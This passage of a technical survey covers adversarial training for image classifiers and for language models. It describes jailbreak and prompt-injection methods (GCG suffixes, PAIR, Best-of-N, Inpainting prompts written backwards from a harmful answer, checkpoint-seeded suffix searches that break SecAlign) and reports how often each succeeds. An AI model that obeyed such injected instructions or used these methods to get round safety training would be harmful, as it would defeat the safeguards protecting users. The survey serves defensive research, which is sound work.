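| The same, with pixel changes up to 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

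With the usual limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, training with the milder attack gave the same robustness as ordinary PGD training and two points more accuracy on unaltered images. Doubling the limit for the milder attack added about four points of robustness against PGD. On a smaller network, ordinary PGD training basically failed once the limit exceeded about 15/255. Training thus worked better when the attack searched a large set of changes incompletely than when it searched a small set thoroughly.

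These attacks are mild in that they stop at a lower cross-entropy, but they still cause errors, so the result fits Robey and colleagues' case against maximising cross-entropy. The gain was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues started from TRADES, a better form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. Adding early stopping and the larger limit raised its robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 57.12%.

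### Robust overfitting

All these comparisons depend on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training usually goes on too long. Partway through, robustness on new images starts to get worse even though robustness on the training images keeps improving, which they called robust overfitting. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

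The remedy is to save the best version of the network during training. Setting aside 1,000 training images was enough to choose it, and the chosen network's robust accuracy was within 0.2 points of the best seen during training. Against a 20-step PGD attack, a large network trained with ordinary PGD and early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, far above every figure in the table of milder attacks. The networks and test settings aren't identical, but the gap is large enough that much of the apparent benefit of scheduled and milder attacks could come from avoiding overfitting. Rice and colleagues say that early stopping alone can match the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms of the time.

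Robust overfitting is a different failure from the sudden collapse of one-step training. A stronger attack on the training images immediately exposes the collapse but not robust overfitting, because a network with robust overfitting does resist attacks on the images it trained on. Rice and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to poor generalisation rather than a weak inner attack. However, Robey and colleagues nearly eliminated the decline by changing only the attacker's objective, which complicates this explanation.

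Adding training data improved robustness more than strengthening the attack did. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. That 6.5-point gain is larger than the 4.6 points Wong and colleagues gained by increasing the training attack from one step to seven on the same type of network, although the two groups used different test attacks. Once the inner attack is reasonably good, the coverage gap can matter more than the search gap.

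### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in the attack

An attacker using GCG on a language model can lengthen the suffix as well as run the search for longer. Long suffixes take more memory and time to optimise, so a developer would prefer to train on short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how well training on short suffixes protects against longer ones.

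Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer that leaves out the usual nonlinear step. The prompt gives it N example points, each with d coordinates and a label that follows a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the label of a new point. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each of their points by a limited distance. If M is M_train in training and M_test in the attack, the expected squared error under attack is at most

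$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^{2}}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^{2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\right)$$

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack's length. If the attacker makes the suffix four times longer, the trainer can hold that term steady by making the training suffix twice as long. Training on 10 and testing on 30, for instance, gives the same ratio as training on 20 and testing on 120.

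A developer can't use the bound to work out how many tokens are enough, because the constants are unknown and real chatbots are far more complicated. The proof also doesn't address search quality. As in certified training, the trainer lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so there is no inner search that could stop early. The theorem is therefore about the attack-set gap, specifically the part that comes from longer attacks of the same kind.

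Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked the trained models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. For every model, GCG's success rate was strongly correlated with the ratio in the theorem. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. That can leave a serious weakness, since an attack that had worked on 90% of requests might still work on about 60%.

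Lengthening the training suffixes brought diminishing returns at around 20 or 30 tokens, and Fu and colleagues judged the shorter lengths sufficient for strong robustness. For Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, training took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

The pattern was less regular for suffix attacks other than GCG. With two of them, success rates fell close to zero on most models, so there was little variation to correlate with the ratio. With two others, the correlation appeared on only some models. Attacks that don't use a suffix gave more informative results. The table shows how often PAIR succeeded against the two models Fu and colleagues tested it on.

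| Suffix length in training | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 30 tokens | 50% | 19% |
| 40 tokens | 44% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Training on even the shortest suffixes helped a lot against PAIR. Longer suffixes brought no clear further benefit, and with only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, saw its success rate fall to 0% on both models once the training suffix reached 20 tokens. Training on a stronger attack of one kind can therefore protect completely against a second kind but stop helping early against a third, and suffix length alone doesn't predict which will happen.

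### Weakening attacks on embeddings and activations

Continuous adversarial training is closely related to latent adversarial training, but it perturbs the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) instead of later activations. Both methods have short inner loops. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses 10 steps of PGD on the embeddings, and the latent training in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16.

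There is much less evidence about the effect of changing the number of attack steps in AI safety training than in training image classifiers. The most useful experiment instead weakens the attack by running it on a reduced copy of the model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this copy by removing the units that seemed to matter least to the loss. They ran the inner attack on the copy, then applied the perturbation it found to the full model. They did this to save computing time, because eight steps of PGD take up about two thirds of the computation in latent training.

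The researchers tested a language model with 1.4 billion weights that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained only a small added module and then attacked the full model with GCG.

| Units removed from the copy used for the inner attack | GCG success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, least important first | 33% |
| 50%, least important first | 89% |
| 75%, least important first | 95% |
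| 25%, at random | 95% |

Without adversarial training, GCG succeeded 97% of the time. Robustness therefore survived a modest approximation of the training attack but almost vanished when the approximation became cruder, rather than declining in proportion to the attack's quality. Much the same happened with one-step training on images. The last row shows that the choice of units to remove matters, not the amount of computation. Removing a random quarter of the units saves as much computation as removing the least important quarter, but the inner attack then no longer finds perturbations that work against the full model.

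The same study suggests that the best inner attack may not be the one that most resembles the real threat. R2D2 trains directly on GCG suffixes. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, it used about 22 times as much computation per training step as latent training. GCG still succeeded on 58% of reviews after R2D2, compared with 2% after latent training. The difference was much smaller on the 1.4-billion-weight model, at 19% after R2D2 and 14% after latent training, and He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more training. A classifier with two labels is also a much simpler target than a chatbot.

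Giving a latent attack more freedom seems to have diminishing returns too. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) varied how many safety-related dimensions of the activations the attack could change, and found that adding dimensions improved robustness only up to a point.

### A stronger search for prompt injections

Attack strength made a much larger difference in a recent experiment on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model on injections that follow fixed templates. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with a search based on PAIR. For every training example, a second language model proposes eight injections, a third scores how well each works on the latest version of the model being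 trained, and this repeats 30 times. SecPO then trains the model on the best of the 240 attempts.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B in both ways and attacked both versions with methods that neither training run had used. Genetic search and TAP use a language model to refine injections over up to 800 attempts. PISmith trains a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning and gives it 10 attempts.

| Test attack | Success after training on fixed templates | Success after training on searched injections |
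|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 7.0% |

A developer who tested only with fixed templates would have seen almost no difference between the two models. The results in the right-hand column also reflect a new loss function, so the stronger search explains only part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues estimate that the search alone reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test attack, and that the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Genetic search and TAP resemble the search used in training, so the PISmith result is better evidence of protection against other kinds of attack.

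The baseline here was very weak compared with the one in the image experiments, since the templates don't adapt to the model at all. The large gain is therefore compatible with the small gains from extra PGD steps, where even the weaker attack followed the current model's gradients. It also doesn't show where further attempts would stop helping, because the comparison is between 240 attempts and none. Chen and colleagues tried attacking the embeddings as a faster alternative to the search, but didn't find it effective.

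The full procedure took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with only 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections they had already found against Llama, without running a new search. Training on these injections with the new loss reduced the success rate of genetic search from 93.7% to 13.3% and that of PISmith from 94.0% to 1.8%. At least for prompt injection, a developer may be able to run one strong search and use its results to train several models.

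## Gradient masking: when the attack fails but the weakness remains

Some of the networks that Wong and colleagues trained against a one-step attack ended up with no robustness against PGD. This was gradient masking, meaning that the weaknesses were still there but the gradients that the one-step attack relied on no longer pointed to them.

### How a weak attack rewards a bent loss

FGSM takes a single full-sized step based on the gradient at the unaltered image. This step finds the worst case if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted range, but it can jump over a peak if the loss curves.

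Suppose an attacker may brighten one pixel by up to 8 levels. The table gives invented losses for two networks that training could produce.

| Change to the pixel | Loss, robust network | Loss, masked network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| +8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both networks the loss rises at first as the pixel gets brighter, so FGSM goes straight to +8. The loss there is 0.4 for the robust network and 0.1 for the masked one, so the outer loop favours the masked one. At +4 the masked network gives the right label a probability of only 8%, but training never includes that change, so nothing reduces the loss there. PGD would find that change in a few small steps.

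Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending in real networks. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient after a random permitted change η:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

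In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a radius of 8/255. For more than 20 passes over the data, the average loss under PGD stayed within 5% of the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as good as the longer one. Around pass 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting.

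FGSM works early in training because a new network is close to linear over short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network had an alignment of 0.85 before training began. They also proved that a randomly initialised one-layer network with very many filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) has an alignment of at least 0.5. Training itself later makes the attack inadequate.

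### One filter can be enough

To see what changes inside a network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment on a network with one layer of four filters, which collapsed in the same way. Afterwards, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On an unaltered image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units behind it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the problem to particular filters.

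Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested Wong and colleagues' suggestion that starting FGSM from a random point helps by adding variety to the pixel changes. They trained a network with ten-step PGD, but pushed every change out to the edge of the permitted range to remove the variety. The network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety does not explain the benefit.

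Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, without randomness, worked about as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). Neither method works at larger radii. One-step training from a random point worked up to a radius of 9/255 but gave zero robust accuracy at 10/255.

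The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The inner attack stays as weak as before, but the penalty keeps the network in a state where a weak attack is enough. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any radius tested, including 32/255. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Ten-step PGD takes about five and a half times as long, judging by the number of gradients it computes.

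Training with two PGD steps only delayed the collapse, which still occurred at larger perturbation radii. GradAlign prevented the collapse there too, but it did not prevent robust overfitting.

### Defences that mask gradients by design

Some defences mask gradients without adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on designs that leave an attacker without useful gradients. The paper described three kinds of gradient masking and a way around each.

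| Kind of masking | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation such as rounding has no useful gradient | Run the operation as usual, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence randomly alters the input or the network, so each gradient is different | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long computation makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously | Rewrite the problem in new variables so that the gradient avoids the long computation |

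These techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training without obfuscated gradients, and their published claims held up.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, used adversarial training with a poor inner attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This step has no useful gradient, so its designers built their own attack for encoded images, trained against seven steps of it, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same model through a smooth version of the encoding, and its accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary PGD training without the encoding gave about 50%. They attribute this to the model having adapted only to the weak attack used in its training.

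They also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it is probably getting stuck.
- Attacks without access to gradients beat attacks that use them, although the extra information should help.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, so the search must be at fault.
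- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- Success does not increase when the attacker may make larger changes.

The thermometer encoding paper had itself reported one of these signs. Attacks transferred from another network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the paper's own gradient attack.

A model can pass these checks and still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. Catastrophic overfitting, for example, doesn't show the first sign, because the collapsed network's gradients mislead a one-step attack like FGSM but not a longer one like PGD, which does far better.

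### What AutoAttack changed

Testing a model with a fixed set of varied attacks removes some of the guesswork. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, for this purpose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

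Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST network went from 64.25% to zero. Robust accuracy fell much less for networks trained with ordinary PGD. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.4%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard was by then using AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences.

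Part of the difference comes from the attacker's objective. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy against the version of PGD that raises cross-entropy, but only 41.2% against the other version. The network's scores were so large that it gave the right label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the computer rounded the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, even though it doesn't change any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein avoid the problem with an objective that divides the margin between two labels' scores by another difference between scores, so multiplying or dividing all the scores by a constant has no effect on it.

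### Masking despite a multi-step attack

TRADES training can produce networks with masked gradients even though it normally runs several attack steps per batch. Its inner loop searches for the altered image whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the original. The outer loop minimizes the cross-entropy on the original image plus that difference multiplied by a weight β.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that the outcome can depend on the random seed. The table shows two networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different seeds.

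| Run | Accuracy, no attack | Against 10 steps of PGD | Against Square Attack | Against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who chose between these networks by their accuracy against PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Square Attack, which uses random search, exposed the problem by doing much better than a gradient attack. Such a result is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

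Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy against PGD was at least 8 points higher than against Square Attack. All ten seeds were unstable when β was 1, seven when it was 3, and none when it was 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made masking more likely.

The suspected cause is the TRADES objective. Because it compares two sets of predictions rather than a prediction with the right label, the network can reach a state where gradient attacks have difficulty making the two sets differ much. In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack is working.

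Wang and colleagues' convergence measure c rose sharply at the same time, because PGD could no longer converge on the jagged loss. A developer can therefore monitor c during training to detect this kind of masking, although this would not detect masking in which the gradient vanishes. Some runs recovered without intervention, which gave Li and colleagues the idea of adding random noise to the training images whenever c passes a threshold.

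### Text classifiers that are too confident

Very large scores can also disrupt attacks on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues showed this without any training. They took a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and multiplied its scores until it was almost 100% confident in every answer. This changed none of its answers, so the classifier was as easy to fool as before. But its accuracy against PWWS, an attack that swaps words, appeared to rise from 20% to 59%.

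The attack failed because it looks for words whose replacement changes the predicted probability, and the probabilities hardly changed. This kind of masking can therefore defeat attacks that never compute a gradient, so comparing them with gradient attacks may not reveal the masking.

An attacker can undo the effect in a copy of the classifier by dividing its scores by a number called the temperature, which restores sensible probabilities. The attacker then searches for adversarial texts using the copy and uses them on the original classifier.

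| Classifier | Accuracy against PWWS | Accuracy after the attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, scores multiplied | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DDi training | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| PGD training without gradient normalisation | 26.70% | not needed |

Latorre and colleagues proposed DDi, a method for mixing the gradients of several attacks. In this experiment, nearly all of its apparent benefit came from overconfidence. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step in DDi that rescales gradients during training. Adding the same step to PGD training produced the same illusory benefit. This shows that a better outer step had little to do with the result, though it doesn't refute the mathematics behind DDi.

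Extreme underconfidence also disrupted attacks. Ordinary calibration didn't fully undo this disruption, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best did.

High temperatures can also make a network more robust in a real sense if the developer applies them during training. Dividing the scores by 200 in the training loss makes the network produce scores that are further apart. This raised accuracy against PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%, even after the attacker rescaled the scores, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point.

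### What counts as masking in a language model

GCG uses gradients less directly than PGD does, because it uses them only to shortlist token swaps, which it then tries. Misleading gradients would produce a poor shortlist, but GCG could still make progress by luck. A low success rate for GCG therefore has at least three possible explanations, which call for different tests.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
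|---|---|---|
| Misleading gradients | Search the same suffixes from a better starting point or without gradients | The new search succeeds on the defended model |
| A token search that is weak on every model | Run GCG and other attacks on the model before the defence | GCG does poorly there too, although other attacks succeed |
| Real but narrow robustness | Run several good searches inside the attack set, then attacks outside it | The searches inside fail and the attacks outside succeed |

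Hu and colleagues ran some of these comparisons on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request. In the Inpainting attack, a separate language model writes natural prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. The circuit breakers defence redirects the activations behind harmful answers towards refusal.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
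|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 88% |

The first row is evidence that GCG is a weak search on this model, because random alterations succeed far more often even though no defence is distorting the gradients. A gradient-free attack beating GCG is a classic warning sign of gradient masking, but it is unreliable here because it appears on the original model as well as the one with circuit breakers. GCG isn't this weak on every model, since it succeeded on 92% of requests against an undefended Qwen2.5-14B.

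Continuous adversarial training seems to produce real but narrow robustness rather than gradient masking. Best-of-N's success rate fell from 99% to zero, and misleading gradients can't explain that drop because Best-of-N doesn't use gradients. But Inpainting, which rewrites the request in natural language, still worked on 88% of requests. Its success rate fell to 32% when Hu and colleagues added varied prompts to the training data and kept the same kind of inner attack.

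In these comparisons, GCG adds a suffix while the other attacks rewrite the request, so a difference between them could come from the search or from the attack set. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, ran a cleaner test that kept the suffixes and the GCG procedure and changed only the starting point.

Yang and colleagues studied StruQ and SecAlign, two fine-tuning defences against prompt injection. The hidden instruction usually told the model to print "Hacked", and the attacker added a suffix to make the model obey. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and developers can save copies along the way. The researchers first found a suffix that worked on an early copy, when the model was still easy to attack. They then used that suffix as the starting point for GCG on the next copy, and repeated this with each copy until they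 reached the finished model.

On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of prompts after 500 steps, and giving it as many steps as the new method used in total helped only slightly. The new method, which starts from suffixes found on earlier copies of the model, raised success rates to as much as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ across the three models tested. A single suffix it optimised on ten prompts also worked on 75.3% of 198 new ones, while the suffix from ordinary GCG worked on none.

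An outside attacker wouldn't normally have the saved copies. But for a model with published weights, Yang and colleagues could make substitutes by blending the weights of the original and defended models in varying proportions. Attacks using these substitutes succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. A suffix from one defended Llama model also worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model, without access to its weights. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to it.

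The experiment shows that GCG's low success rate against SecAlign did not reflect real robustness to suffixes, since the attack set already contained suffixes that worked. It is less clear that misleading gradients caused the low rate. SecAlign has no gradient attack in its training loop, so training doesn't directly reward the model for defeating one. And the success rate of BEAST, an attack that builds suffixes without gradients, rose from 0% to 80% when it used the same series of starting points. If bad gradients had been the only obstacle, BEAST should have done better from the usual starting point.

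More likely, small changes to a poor suffix barely affect the defended model's loss, so neither search gets a useful signal for improving the suffix. This resembles the overconfident text classifiers more than catastrophic overfitting. A tester could isolate the gradient's role by running GCG on the model before and after the defence, with both its usual gradient-based shortlist of tokens and a random one. If the gradient-based shortlist beats the random one before the defence but not after it, the defence has made the gradients useless for choosing tokens.

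## Refusal training tested on attacks it did not train on

SecAlign trains a model on injections that its developers prepared in advance. Several other methods generate attacks against a chatbot while training it to refuse harmful requests. The resulting models resist GCG well, but in the hardest published test, natural-language prompts still got harmful answers to most requests.

### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

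R2D2 dates from February 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, although later methods borrowed its loss. To save time, it kept a pool of suffixes and improved them rather than starting afresh each round. According to *HarmBench*, a full GCG attack on one request took about 20 minutes on an A100 processor, so attacking eight requests from scratch in each of 500 rounds would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 finished in 128 processor-hours. It also reset a fifth of the pool every 50 rounds to keep the suffixes varied.

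Let x be a request with its suffix, t the harmful answer that GCG aims for, and r a fixed refusal. The outer loop minimises

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The term with t makes the harmful answer less likely, and the term with r makes the refusal more likely. L_keep is the loss on ordinary conversations. Without it, the model could get a low total loss by refusing everything.

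After this training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Running GCG for longer didn't make its loss low, but the SecAlign results show that this is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. R2D2 helped less against PAIR and TAP. These attacks rewrite the request, which a suffix search can't do however long it runs, so this failure comes from the attack-set gap. *HarmBench* similarly concludes that robust training may need several different kinds of attack.

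### Moving the attack to embeddings and activations

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffix search with an attack on the embeddings. In each of ten steps, the attacker shifts the embedding of every token in the request to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. No embedding may move by more than 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. The outer loop is much like R2D2's, but it largely stops training on the refusal or the harmful answer once that part of the loss is low enough. A variant called CAPO instead trains the model to prefer the refusal by a set margin relative to the original model, and needs no ordinary conversations in training.

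One such attack takes about 1/128 as many passes through the model as an R2D2 attack, and the whole training run takes 1/299 as many as R2D2's. Xhonneux and colleagues reported up to 100% robustness against attacks that included GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. But they tested only 40 requests, and an attack that works on 5% of requests would fail on all 40 about one time in eight.

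Sheshadri and colleagues added attacks on the activations at four layers. Their attacker minimises the same loss as the trainer, but with the refusal and the harmful answer swapped. They also trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the same refusals without an attacker, which shows how much the attacks contribute. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

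| Test attack | Original model | Refusal training, no attacker | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (a gradient-guided token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

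Against four of the five attacks, most of the improvement came from refusal training alone. Against the fifth, PAIR, the success rate fell only when training included the inner attack. The attacker therefore does change the model, but comparing the finished model with the original greatly overstates the attacker's contribution. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the model by hand and found it relatively difficult, though some prompts worked.

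MixAT, from 2025, reintroduces text attacks into training by combining embedding attacks with rewritten requests or, in a version called MixAT-GCG, with GCG suffixes. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) say MixAT's running time is comparable to that of continuous training. On the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B, they measured an average attack success rate of 3.1% across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

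### Why attacks on embeddings might carry over to text

Continuous training does not include text attacks in its attack set. If two tokens have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, swapping one for the other moves the embedding by 1.41 times that length, about 28 times the usual training limit of 0.05 times that length. GCG is a text attack, so it is surprising that the training helps against it at all.

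*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It takes the simplified transformer from the theorem on suffix length and adds an embedding matrix, which turns each input into an embedding. Training attacks shift the embeddings by up to ε, and test attacks shift M of the N input examples by up to ρ. The expected loss under the test attack is then at most

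$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^{2}/N^{2}\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^{4}}{\sigma_{\min}^{4}+\epsilon^{4}}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix. A larger ε increases the denominator, so stronger attacks on the embeddings lower the bound on what an attack on the inputs can do.

The effect can be tiny. If the smallest singular value is 1, a training limit of 0.05 increases the denominator by only 0.0006%. Training also determines the singular values, so a different ε might change them in a way that cancels the benefit. The theorem's test attack also makes small continuous changes, whereas GCG replaces one token with another. The theorem shows that robustness can transfer from embeddings to inputs in one simple model, but the evidence for chatbots comes from experiments.

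The bound suggests that keeping the singular values from being very large or very small could improve the training. Adding a penalty on their spread gave mixed results. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with ordinary continuous training to 15.6% with the penalty, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%, although the model gave much better answers to ordinary questions.

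### A prompt written backwards from the answer

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreaks and sorts them into seven kinds by how they work. Nine of them, including GCG, use a model's gradients or probabilities to guide a search. The other six kinds make small edits to the text, have another language model rewrite the request, use persuasion or role-play, spread the request over several turns, exploit weak spots such as rare languages, or mutate ready-made templates. Most of the 34 need only ordinary access to the chatbot.

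In February 2026, Hu and colleagues tested the trained models with five different kinds of attack. These included GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N (which makes random edits to the request) and a direct attack (which repeats the original request in the hope that the model eventually complies).

The fifth attack, Inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model can fill in a prompt that would plausibly come before it. An ordinary language model can't easily do this because it writes from left to right.

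The table shows how often each attack succeeded against versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of requests that the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
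| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Sampled prompts, no inner attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Sampled prompts with inner attack | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The three earlier methods look strong against every attack except Inpainting, which succeeded on every request counted as broken in their rows of the "at least one" column. A developer who tested MixAT-GCG with only the other four attacks would have found success rates of at most 4%. Even the "at least one" figures are lower bounds, since the five attacks don't include persuasion or multi-turn conversations.

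Hu and colleagues explain the failures by separating two errors. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over everything people might ask, R_emp the same average over the training requests, and R_found the average loss that the inner attack actually reached. Their split then amounts to

$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{data coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

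The optimisation error is the search gap, and the coverage error is the coverage gap. No term corresponds to the attack-set gap because both averages use the same attack set.

They also classify prompts by why they work. A GCG suffix exploits quirks of one model and often fails on others. An Inpainting prompt is text that would naturally lead to the harmful answer, so it tends to work on any model that has learned from similar data. In their tests, Inpainting prompts made for the original Llama-3-8B transferred to five other models much better than GCG strings or random edits did. A gradient search around a fixed request is unlikely to find Inpainting-style prompts.

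### Training on sampled prompts

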